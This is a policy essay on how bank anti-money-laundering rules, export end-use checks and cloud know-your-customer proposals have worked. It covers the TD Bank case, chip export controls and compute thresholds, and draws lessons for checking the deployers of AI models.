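Banks "only marginally differentiated" between high-risk and low-risk customers, if at all, according to the researchers' summary of their published article, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024). The main exceptions were the Pakistani applicants and the emails that demanded secrecy, and banks refused and ignored both more often. Before they had the results, the researchers asked 116 scholars of international political economy to predict them, and the scholars expected banks to react strongly to risk.

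Revenue made no significant difference either. That counts against the theory that banks knowingly accept bad customers for the fees, since a bank seeking fees should have preferred the company with $30 million in revenue. The researchers think banks follow standard routines that leave little room for judging each customer. That fits their finding that about a third of the replies asking for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. The assistant who wrote the email could apparently have satisfied those banks with their own passport. An employee can easily check that a passport copy has arrived, but needs time and some skill to work out who really controls a company.

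An AI developer with thousands of deployers would also have to rely on routines. It might do better to ask for facts that an employee or a program can check, such as an agent's permissions, than to ask staff to judge overall risk.

An email is only a first contact, though, and a bank may look much more closely once it has an application form and documents. The experiment also does not test how banks monitor customers after that, or measure how many criminals hold accounts.

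Some evidence suggests that criminals do get bank accounts. Sometimes the bank seems to have missed something obvious. For example, prosecutors alleged that 176 Bank of America customers gave the same small home as their address. In other cases, criminals use someone else's account. ProPublica reports that Chinese-language channels on the messaging service Telegram offer to rent American bank accounts to scammers, who use them to move victims' money into cryptocurrency. The original account holder may have passed every check. A deployer could similarly pass an identity check and then let somebody else use its access to a model.

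### Refusing whole groups of customers

Banks sometimes refuse a whole group of customers, or close their accounts, rather than examine each one. Critics call this de-risking. It commonly affects money-transfer businesses, charities that work in war zones, and small banks in poor countries. Banks have an incentive to do this because they may face a large penalty if a risky customer turns out to be a criminal, but lose only a little revenue if they turn away an honest one.

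The experiment on banks found something similar at the application stage. The Pakistani applicants offered the same consulting services as the New Zealand company and had the same owner. Under a risk-based system, banks should have asked them more questions. Instead, more banks refused them or did not reply. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks mostly accept or reject customers rather than adjust how closely they check them.

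This is good evidence that a customer's country alone can lead to a refusal. It doesn't show how many existing customers lose their accounts, or how often this happens because banks fear penalties rather than because the accounts are unprofitable. Still, developers would probably behave similarly if a law made them liable for their deployers. A small foreign company that tests other firms' security would bring in little revenue and need a lot of checking, so a developer might turn away all such companies.

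### What happens to the reports

Banks and other institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions.

Investigators use this material. IRS criminal investigators searched it in 94 percent of their cases. In 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, the main suspect appeared in at least one report. But only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with a report, usually a suspicious activity report, so for the IRS the reports mostly add evidence to cases that began some other way. The FBI links reports to 38.8 percent of its active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1 percent of those into international terrorism.

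These figures come from searching for reports linked to investigations, so they don't measure how many reports were worth filing. The FBI's numbers allow a rough estimate. In the five FBI programs that FinCEN lists, subjects of investigation appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly 0.4 percent of a year's filings. The useful share must be higher, because the IRS, state police and many other agencies also use the reports, and a report can become useful years later. Still, most reports probably never contribute to a case. A bank can be punished for failing to file a report but rarely for filing an unnecessary one, so it has good reason to file when in doubt.

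FinCEN also surveyed about 1,400 people who search the reports, and 91 percent said the data were valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. All these numbers come from agencies that run or use the system, not from an independent audit.

Banks make much less use of the voluntary channel for sharing suspicions with one another. More than 7,200 institutions have registered for it, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4 percent, mention it. Some banks may use the channel without mentioning it. Still, if AI developers had a similar voluntary channel for warning one another about deployers, they might not use it often.

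### How much money the authorities recover

Another way to judge the system is by how much money it takes from criminals. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that money-laundering controls affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. This is the money authorities intercept each year divided by the money crime generates. The passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts these amounts at about $3 billion and $3 trillion.

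Official estimates are also very low. According to interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, the United Nations put the worldwide rate at 0.2 percent in 2011, and the European police agency Europol put the European rate at 1.1 percent in 2016.

The $3 trillion figure is partly guesswork, since criminals don't declare their income. But even if the true figure were only a tenth as large, the authorities would be recovering just 1 percent, so Pol's broad conclusion that criminals keep nearly all their money would still hold.

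A more serious objection is that the recovery rate does not measure deterrence. A burglar alarm can prevent thefts without recovering any stolen goods. Customer checks might similarly persuade some people not to commit a crime, or force others to move money in slower and more expensive ways. Reports can also help convict people whose money is long gone. Pol partly accepts the measure's limits in an earlier article, *Uncomfortable truths?*, which calls the recovery rate an "interim proxy" for effectiveness.

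The objection is a reason the benefits could be larger than Pol's figure suggests, but it is not evidence that they are. Deterrence is hard to measure because researchers would need to know how much crime there would be without the rules, and nearly every country now has them. The experiments give some reason to doubt that the rules deter much crime, at least at incorporation firms, because having to send a dozen emails is not much of an obstacle to a criminal who wants an anonymous company.

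FinCEN has clearer results from a small program that helps victims of online fraud recover stolen money. In fiscal year 2025, the program received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. This recovery rate can't be fairly compared with Pol's much lower one, because these cases begin when somebody reports a particular theft and the authorities can look for that money immediately. For AI agents, this supports having a quick way to report harm and suspend access, in addition to any initial checks.

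### What the checks cost

Pol estimates that banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. This comparison treats recovered money as the only benefit, so the objection about deterrence applies here too. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, asks the better question of whether taxpayers get value for what they spend once all the costs and benefits are counted, although the benefits are hard to count.

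American officials evidently think the rules cost too much. FinCEN credits its deregulation with $10 billion in savings, according to the law firm Sidley's note *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

Asking customers for identification probably costs less than monitoring them. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief on the first experiment, points out that incorporation firms in poor countries tended to follow the standard better than firms in rich ones, which would be odd if compliance were expensive. Monitoring requires a bank to maintain software and pay people to investigate alerts. The bank also has to expand both as its business grows, an expense TD Bank tried to avoid.

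### TD Bank

On October 10, 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain a lawful anti-money-laundering program, among other charges. The bank had monitoring software, employees who investigated alerts, and managers who supervised them. But according to the Department of Justice, the software covered about 8 percent of the bank's transactions by volume. It left out most checks, many other types of transaction, and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries routine payments such as wages and bills. About $18.3 trillion in transactions went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

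People inside the bank knew about this gap. America's Credit Unions' *TD Bank to Pay Record $3 Billion for BSA/AML Violations*, a trade association's summary of FinCEN's order, states that senior compliance managers knew the unmonitored payments carried a risk of crime. When the software did raise alerts, the bank let them pile up and reduced the backlog only gradually, which delayed reports and account closures. Executives also enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. This included the budget for catching launderers, even as the bank took on more business and risk.

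FinCEN found that TD Bank had failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions totaling about $1.5 billion. Some of the bank's employees took part in at least two of the criminal schemes, according to *‘Static’ Compliance Costs TD Bank Record AML Penalty, Asset Cap*, a report by the news service moneylaundering.com.

TD Bank is one extreme case, so we can't infer from it how many other banks have similar gaps. But it shows why a regulator should ask both whether a company monitors its activity and what share of that activity the monitoring covers. An AI developer could have excellent safeguards on its own API and weaker ones, or none, on traffic that reaches its models through resellers, and a regulator might not be able to tell this from its published policy.

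The bank agreed to pay $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024). The Justice Department's share was over $1.8 billion, as IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports, and FinCEN's was $1.3 billion. FinCEN had already fined the bank in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity. This time the bank also had to accept a limit on its total US assets, which regulators can lower if the bank does not fix its compliance program. Financial Services Perspectives (2024), a legal blog, suggests that the limit may eventually hurt the bank's value more than the fines, since it stops the American business from growing.

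## End-use checks in export control: how they work and their record

A bank can monitor a customer's payments for as long as the account stays open, but an exporter usually loses sight of its product at delivery. Suppliers therefore do most of their export-control checks before the sale, and the government sends officials abroad to see where some of the goods ended up.

In the United States, the State Department controls exports of weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The bureau's rules still apply to many American products after they leave the country, so a trader in Singapore who resells an American machine may need a licence from the bureau.

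### Listed items and forbidden uses

The simplest kind of control is a list. The Commerce Control List describes sensitive items by their technical traits, and an exporter whose product matches an entry needs a licence to send it to certain countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an entry for certain computers, including "neural computers". Exporters can see clearly from a list whether they need a licence, but somebody has to foresee and describe each dangerous item. Weapons programs also use many items that nobody would think to list.

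In the early 1990s, the United States added catch-all controls, which apply to any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that it will directly or indirectly help someone make or use nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons. An exporter can ship an ordinary laptop to most countries without a licence, but has to apply for one if they know that a foreign missile designer will use it. Other rules restrict sales to particular users, whatever the stated use.

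A general-purpose AI model is more like the laptop than a listed item, because the same model can write marketing emails or help with a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to laws that single out models by their technical traits, and their objection also applies to controlling models only by a list.

### One sale, from order to inspection

Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders a corrosion-resistant pump from an American manufacturer and says the pump is for a fertiliser plant in Malaysia.

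The manufacturer first classifies the pump by comparing its materials and capacity with the entries on the Commerce Control List. Some pumps of this type are on the list because chemical weapons plants need them too. If this pump is listed, the manufacturer needs a licence to sell it to Malaysia.

Next, the manufacturer screens the trader, the plant and the shipping agent against government lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people that officials consider a threat to American security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to supply them, often even with ordinary goods, and now has little chance of getting one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the bureau granted 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, compared with more than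 2,100 under the Biden administration.

A listed company can evade a list of names by setting up another company. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded by putting addresses on the Entity List for the first time. *Export Enforcement*, its review of that year, reports that the 16 addresses in Hong Kong and Turkey housed hundreds of shell companies, which had diverted more than $130 million in high-priority goods to Russia.

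The manufacturer also asks for a signed end-user statement, in which the buyer names the plant that will use the pump, describes what the plant will do with it, and usually promises not to resell it without permission. The statement is only the buyer's own account, like the answers a company gives its bank about who owns it.

Red flags are signs that an order is abnormal. The trader might offer cash for an expensive pump, turn down the usual installation and training, or give a freight company's warehouse as the final address. An exporter that notices a red flag must resolve its suspicion before shipping. It could phone the plant and ask an engineer there about the order.

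If the pump needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to the bureau, which processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. The bureau can refuse, or it can approve the sale on conditions, such as that the pump stays at the named plant. It can also send an official to visit the plant first, which it calls a pre-license check.

Once the pump reaches Singapore, the trader could still send it to another country. Moving goods through a third country, called transshipment, is often legal, but it is also a common way to hide where they are going. Some months later, an American official may visit the Malaysian plant and ask to see the pump. This is a post-shipment verification, the other type of end-use check.

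### What an exporter has to know

If the pump is a simpler model not on the list, the manufacturer can normally sell it to the plant without a licence. The catch-all rule applies only if the manufacturer knows about a forbidden use, so the rule's scope depends largely on what "know" means.

Under the regulations, an exporter has knowledge of a forbidden use if it is certain of that use or aware of a high probability of it. CSET explains that an exporter that deliberately avoids learning the facts, which lawyers call wilful blindness, is treated as knowing them if the forbidden use turns out to be real. A sales manager who tells the Singapore trader "I'd rather not hear who it's for" therefore makes the manufacturer's legal position worse.

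This standard would suit AI developers in some ways. A developer would not have to investigate every deployer in depth, but it could not ignore a fertiliser company whose AI agent kept asking about nerve agents. However, a developer with thousands of deployers may have warning signs in its records that no employee has seen. A regulator would need to decide whether an automatic alert that nobody read counts as knowledge.

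The bureau can fine an exporter that broke the rules unwittingly, but a knowing violation usually brings a larger penalty. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the subcommittee's majority staff, criticises the bureau for bringing too few charges of knowing violations against chip companies. Banks must include specified elements in their compliance programs and have someone outside the bank review them. The report found that the bureau imposed neither requirement on the chip companies.

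### When the government knows more than the exporter

Intelligence agencies may know that the fertiliser plant is a front, while the pump manufacturer has no way of finding out. The bureau can then tell the manufacturer, in an "is informed" letter or orally, that it now needs a licence for a given export, even if the item would otherwise not need one. The bureau would probably refuse the licence.

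CSET applies this to AI with a hypothetical case. A foreign company plans to transfer an American AI model to another organisation overseas, and the bureau believes the recipient might use it to develop a missile. The bureau could inform the company that the transfer needs a licence, even though the model is not on any list. In June 2026 the government did use its export powers in an order to Anthropic, an AI developer.

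The bureau also sends "red flag" and "supplier list" letters, which warn a company about foreign parties that may divert its goods but do not by themselves impose a licence requirement. It sent more than 40 of these in 2024, and had to publish guidance on how they differ from "is informed" letters.

Through these letters, the government can give information to the one company that can stop the sale, and do so faster than it could issue a new regulation. Banks, by contrast, mostly send information to the government and hear little back. Such letters would be useful for AI agents, since a developer may not know that a deployer whose paperwork looks legitimate works for a foreign weapons program. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the government has to write separately to any other developer that offers a similar model.

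### Help that needs no shipment

An export can take place entirely within the United States. If the pump manufacturer shows controlled technical drawings to an engineer in its Boston office who is a foreign citizen without permanent US residence, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country. Companies that work with controlled technology therefore have to check some of their own employees as well as their customers.

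A separate rule covers what Americans do, whatever technology they use. No "US person", which includes American companies and their foreign branches, may support the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction abroad without a licence. Support includes supplying goods, making a shipment easier, and performing a contract or service that may help the forbidden work.

CSET points out that an American who uses an AI model to help develop a new biological weapon, anywhere in the world, already breaks the rule. The model can be American or foreign, and anyone may be able to download it, because the rule restricts the person's help and not the software. This matters for open-weight models, which a developer cannot take back after release. An American AI developer is itself a US person, so it would probably also break the rule by serving a foreign laboratory that it knew was working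 on such a weapon.

The government has used this power for purposes other than weapons. In October 2022, it restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, on the grounds that the chips could end up in military supercomputers. Two months later, Congress allowed the bureau to also control Americans' support for foreign military, security and intelligence services.

The rule does not cover foreigners abroad who use technology outside American jurisdiction, or activity entirely inside the United States that involves no foreigners. It also depends on knowledge or a notice from the bureau, so an AI developer that genuinely does not know what a laboratory is doing would not break it.

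### Subsidiaries of listed companies

For most of its history, the Entity List applied only to the companies named on it, so an exporter could supply a listed company's unlisted subsidiary without a special licence. *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* (2024) reports that a US House committee urged the bureau to extend listings automatically to related Chinese companies.

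The bureau did so on September 29, 2025. Its affiliates rule covered any foreign company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed companies, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains. The bureau counted indirect ownership and added stakes together, so the rule applied to a factory if two listed companies each owned 30 percent of it.

The Affiliates Rule took effect immediately, and exporters had to research who owned their customers. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, says this was hard for businesses without ready access to ownership information. Banks also have trouble identifying beneficial owners, but they can at least ask their own customers. An exporter that sells through a trader may have to trace the owners of a company it has never spoken to.

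The rule was in force for about six weeks before the bureau suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade deal. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since extended the suspension until January 10, 2027. On the day of that extension, China's commerce ministry also extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

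For now, a listed company's wholly owned subsidiary can usually buy what its parent cannot, although a careful exporter would treat the ownership as a red flag. The suspension was unrelated to how well the rule worked. A government could likewise bargain away customer checks on AI companies, particularly if they mainly affected customers in one country.

### What the inspectors find

An end-use check starts when a specialist in the United States searches shipping and licence records for risky exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, describes the next steps. American officials notify the foreign government, the company or both, and arrange a date. An export control officer, usually based at an American embassy or consulate, visits the company, looks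 for the item and collects evidence such as photographs. The specialist then recommends a rating, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

A favourable rating means the company is using the item as the rules and any licence allow. An unfavourable rating means there are signs of a violation, for example that someone has moved the item to another user. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or did not exist at its address.

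An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the company on an internal watch list, so that officials examine its future licence applications more closely. An unfavourable rating should also start a preliminary investigation. After an unverified rating, the bureau may put the company on the public Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. An exporter must then get a signed statement from the company before sending it any goods, even those that need no licence.

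In fiscal year 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before the bureau decided on a licence, so nearly all the checks could detect a diversion but not prevent it.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2024 that about 25 percent of checks end in an unfavourable or unverified rating. The State Department runs a separate program called Blue Lantern for weapons, with checks before and after licensing and after shipment. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Blue Lantern End-Use Monitoring Report* gives its results for 2022:

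| Checks | Total | Unfavourable | Unverified | Share with a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022 | 174 | 2 | 29 | 18% |
| Commerce, related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2023 | 502 | 36 | 65 | 20% |
| State Department, Blue Lantern, fiscal 2022 | 226 | 67 | no such rating | 30% |

The Blue Lantern share rose above one-third in fiscal 2024, according to *Defense export checks find continued problems* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It fell back below one-third in 2025, according to the firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*.

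Officials choose shipments that already look risky, and a bad result often falls well short of proof, so these shares do not mean that a fifth or a third of all sensitive exports are diverted or misused. In the Commerce figures, 94 of the 132 bad results were unverified. The unfavourable Blue Lantern cases in 2022 arose because foreign companies did not respond or gave information that did not match the licence application. The State Department documented no diversions that year but found three unauthorised transfers to other parties.

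Even so, the checks seem worth doing. An officer who visits an address may find no company there, which no form would have revealed. Findley and colleagues' emails to banks and incorporation firms suggest that many firms would have accepted the paperwork.

### How officials choose and follow up

The main weakness is in the work done before and after the visit. The Russia audit found that specialists used spreadsheets to search millions of shipping records by hand, each with their own method. One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use the bureau's guidelines on which shipments to choose.

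The auditors then examined the files for 157 checks. For 111, the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence, and for seven, the specialists could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's report of the visit. Supervisors had approved ratings without seeing the evidence.

Follow-up was uneven. Seven of the 38 unfavourable checks had not led to an investigation. For 15 of the 94 unverified checks, the specialists had not added the company to the watch list, and for 19 more they did so only after the auditors asked. One addition came 706 days after the bureau closed the check. Another company did not respond to the inspectors and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended putting it on the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

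A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024. The bureau had left 99 of them open, and 23 of those had never taken place. Managers learned this from the auditors, partly because their software could not alert them to overdue checks.

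These were ordinary lapses in which somebody forgot to close a file or add a name to a list, much as TD Bank let its alerts pile up. An AI developer could automate much of this work, for example by blocking a deployer's access to new tools until an employee has closed an open inquiry.

### Few inspectors, and only where governments allow them

The China audit counted 174 checks on about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2024, or roughly one in 10,000. The bureau reasonably objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction, and many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. Comparing checks with licence applications is better, though still rough, since officers also check goods that needed no licence. The 1,840 checks in 2025 equalled about 6 percent of that year's applications.

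The bureau has never had many inspectors. In 2022 and 2023 it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad. For countries outside the officers' regions, it sent pairs of agents from the United States, who could do 25 to 30 checks in a week but returned only every two or three years. According to the Senate report, four large American chip companies exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, at a time when traders there were helping Russia to get chips. With so few inspectors, the bureau carried out five checks in Armenia in two fiscal years and none in neighbouring Georgia.

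GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that employees of another Commerce Department agency, the International Trade Administration, do some of the checks. The trade agency's main job is to promote American exports, and GAO warned that nobody had given its staff guidance on how to keep conflicting duties apart.

The bureau is growing. It had 12 officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told Congress that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for money to have 65. He said that its enforcement resources were still "spread too thin".

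More officers would not solve the problem of access. An American official has no right to enter a factory in China, so a check depends on the company's cooperation and often on its government's. When auditors recommended that the bureau work out how many risky shipments it should inspect, the bureau refused, partly because the number depends on which places its officers can enter. The House committee concluded that meaningful checks in China were not possible and called for a new agreement with Beijing or tighter limits on exports.

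The bureau responds mainly by punishing refusals to cooperate with checks. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Hull (2023) described a rule that made it easier to put companies on the Entity List when they or their government do not cooperate. This gives an honest Chinese company a reason to press its government to let the inspectors in, but the company may suffer for a decision it could not change.

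A developer has an advantage over an export inspector because it needs no foreign government's permission to look at traffic on its own servers, or to ask a deployer for its agent's tool settings before granting access. The developer would need the deployer's cooperation to look inside the deployer's systems, but it could make that cooperation a condition of access to the model.

### Advanced AI chips

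The closest test of end-use controls for AI is the American attempt to keep advanced AI chips from China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes how the United States has tightened its controls since 2018 to limit China's access to advanced chips and the AI they make possible. AI chips are hard to control because they are small and valuable, and many civilian companies have good reasons to buy them.

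Nobody knows how many chips have reached China illegally. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants more money for enforcement, puts the amount at billions of dollars' worth, many of them routed through shell companies and intermediaries. The figure comes from recent Justice Department cases, so it covers only what investigators have found and includes charges that prosecutors have not yet proved. It also doesn't measure what share of China's chips arrived illegally.

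The largest case is a March 2026 indictment in New York. Prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers made by Super Micro, an American company, without the required licences. The servers allegedly went through companies in South-East Asia that posed as the buyers and hid the real ones. One of the accused co-founded Super Micro and was a senior executive and board member there.

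If the charges are true, the case exposes two weaknesses in export control. One is that the first buyer was in a region with very few inspectors. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* noted that a single export control officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia. The other is that export control relies on suppliers to check their customers, which works badly if someone senior at the supplier wants the sale to go through. TD Bank had a smaller version of this problem when employees joined in the laundering.

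The bureau and the courts imposed about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and in February 2026 the bureau announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. The annual totals depend heavily on single cases. Cadence, a chip-design software company, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties in 2025. Larger fines may make exporters more careful, but a smuggler who expects to close a shell company within months has little reason to fear them.

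### Conditions on chips for China

Until January 2026, the United States normally refused licences to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. On January 13, the bureau began considering applications case by case so that some sales could go ahead under supervision. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) sets out the conditions.

Some of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay orders in the United States or use up factory capacity that American customers need. Total shipments to China may not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to American users. The chips must also pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff.

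The other conditions are customer checks that go further than most of those banks do. The licence holder must identify and document users further down the chain, restrict resale, disclose who will use the chips remotely, and prevent unauthorised remote use. An American bank generally has no such duties towards a foreign bank's customers.

Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this in China. A buyer can move chips after they arrive, shell companies can hide who benefits, and the Chinese government deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military technology. The exporter would be making promises about companies it cannot inspect.

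Sales under the conditions also started slowly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200 chips to China, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). China's own policy may be one reason. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves imports selectively and sometimes requires companies to buy Chinese chips as well. They add that stricter monitoring gives a country more reason to build its own supply. AI developers would face a similar limit, because a deployer that dislikes a developer's questions can switch to an open-weight model.

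### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors cannot visit every data centre, so some researchers want the chips themselves to provide evidence of their location. One method is to time a signal's round trip. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

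Nvidia has developed software that can indicate which country a chip is in. It appears to work only on the company's newer Blackwell chips, and Nvidia stresses that it cannot use the software to switch a chip off. Early versions of such systems are accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from northern China but may not be enough near a border. They also cannot locate a chip while it is in a warehouse or on a ship.

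Avellar (2026) suggests using signal delays as a first check in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. If a chip stopped answering or seemed to be in the wrong country, an inspector could ask for a live video tour of the data centre, then visit in person if doubts remained. Video is cheaper than travel, but a smuggler could stage it or generate it with AI. Because the bureau has few staff, Avellar proposes that private auditors do some of the work under government accreditation, which does not yet exist.

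Location is also the easiest thing to check. Avellar would have exporters identify the user by searching company filings for hidden links to listed organisations, which works before a sale but does not let them monitor the customer afterwards. Exporters would check the use by comparing the customer's declaration with public evidence of its business. That might expose a furniture company that orders 5,000 AI chips, but probably not a real data-centre operator with one forbidden client.

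Such an operator could keep every chip where the licence requires and rent the computing power to a company in Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) announced a rule against this kind of remote access on November 16, but officials had already been trying for years to find out who rents American computing power.

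## 2009 to 2024: cloud computing and the proposed customer identification rule

For many years, a company might need a licence under American export law to ship a powerful computer abroad, but it could usually let a foreign customer use the same computer over the internet without one. This distinction goes back to questions that the Bureau of Industry and Security received in October 2008, when cloud computing was still new.

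### Three letters on cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that a company that rents out computing power is not an exporter and does not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It said this in an advisory opinion, a letter that explains how the bureau applies its rules to particular facts. The bureau reasoned that the company sends the customer no goods, software or technology. If the customer exports data from the rented computers, the cloud company is not normally the exporter.

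The letter made an exception for weapons work. The rule against Americans helping foreign weapons programs also covers services, so a cloud company needed a licence if it knew its computers would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the person who sent the questions had told the bureau that cloud companies could not see what their customers were running. A company in that position would rarely know enough for the exception to apply.

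Two more letters followed. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) explains that the 2011 letter dealt with foreign technicians who maintain a cloud company's servers. The company did not have to treat their access to the servers as an export of everything customers had stored there.

The third letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), was about software that customers use remotely without downloading. A foreign customer sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, while the software stays on the server. The bureau therefore saw no export of software, even when the customer was a foreign government agency using restricted encryption software.

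By the same reasoning, letting a foreign customer use an AI model through an API would not be an export of the model.

The letters let cloud companies serve foreign customers without checking each one's work. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011), a law firm's note on the first two letters, observed that they placed the burden of compliance on the user. That works for an honest engineering firm that stores controlled drawings online, but it does little about a customer who has rented the server to break the law.

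### An order aimed at hackers

Hackers had good reasons to rent American servers. They could carry out an attack, abandon the server and rent another before investigators obtained the records for the first. If they rented through a foreign reseller, the American cloud company might have no record of them.

On January 19, 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues (2021) point out in *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* that the order relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that President Obama had declared in 2015.

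The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules but did not bind any cloud company. The department asked for early comments in September 2021 and received 21. It took more than two more years to publish a full proposal, and by then AI had given the government another reason to find out who was renting computers.

### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them. A government can therefore learn a lot about who is training such models from a small number of cloud companies. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed making those companies check their largest customers.

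Egan and Heim were partly responding to a gap in the controls on AI chips. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could still rent one through the cloud. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned this, but Egan and Heim preferred supervised access. A government cannot take back a chip after export, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They also thought a ban would push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and building their own.

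#### The threshold

Checks would begin only when a customer used a very large amount of computing power, measured as the total number of calculations its chips could perform. A cloud company can work this out from its bills:

*total calculations = number of chips × calculations per second per chip × seconds rented*

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations per second could do at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. The real total would be lower because chips seldom run at full capacity.

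Egan and Heim suggested setting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models at the time. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

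A cloud company doesn't always know in advance how much computing power a customer will use. Egan and Heim argued that nobody rents thousands of chips without talking to a salesperson first. For customers whose use grows gradually, the company could set alerts at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the checks. They expected few borderline cases, since most customers would use either far less than the threshold or far more.

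The threshold keeps costs down but excludes some smaller models that, Egan and Heim acknowledge, already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. They leave those to other safeguards. The threshold would be a poor guide to the risks of AI agents, because an agent with permission to delete a company's database may need very little computing power to do it.

#### Lessons from banks

Egan and Heim based much of their scheme on banking regulation and also drew lessons from its failures. For more than a decade, banks widely ignored the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and regulators did not enforce them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply across the industry. Egan and Heim concluded that a scheme for cloud companies would need penalties large enough to matter. They also suggested rewarding employees who report violations.

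Customers might split up their activity to stay below the threshold, as some bank customers do. An AI developer could divide a training project among several accounts or several cloud companies. To detect this, each company would have to look for linked accounts among its own customers, and the companies would have to share information with each other.

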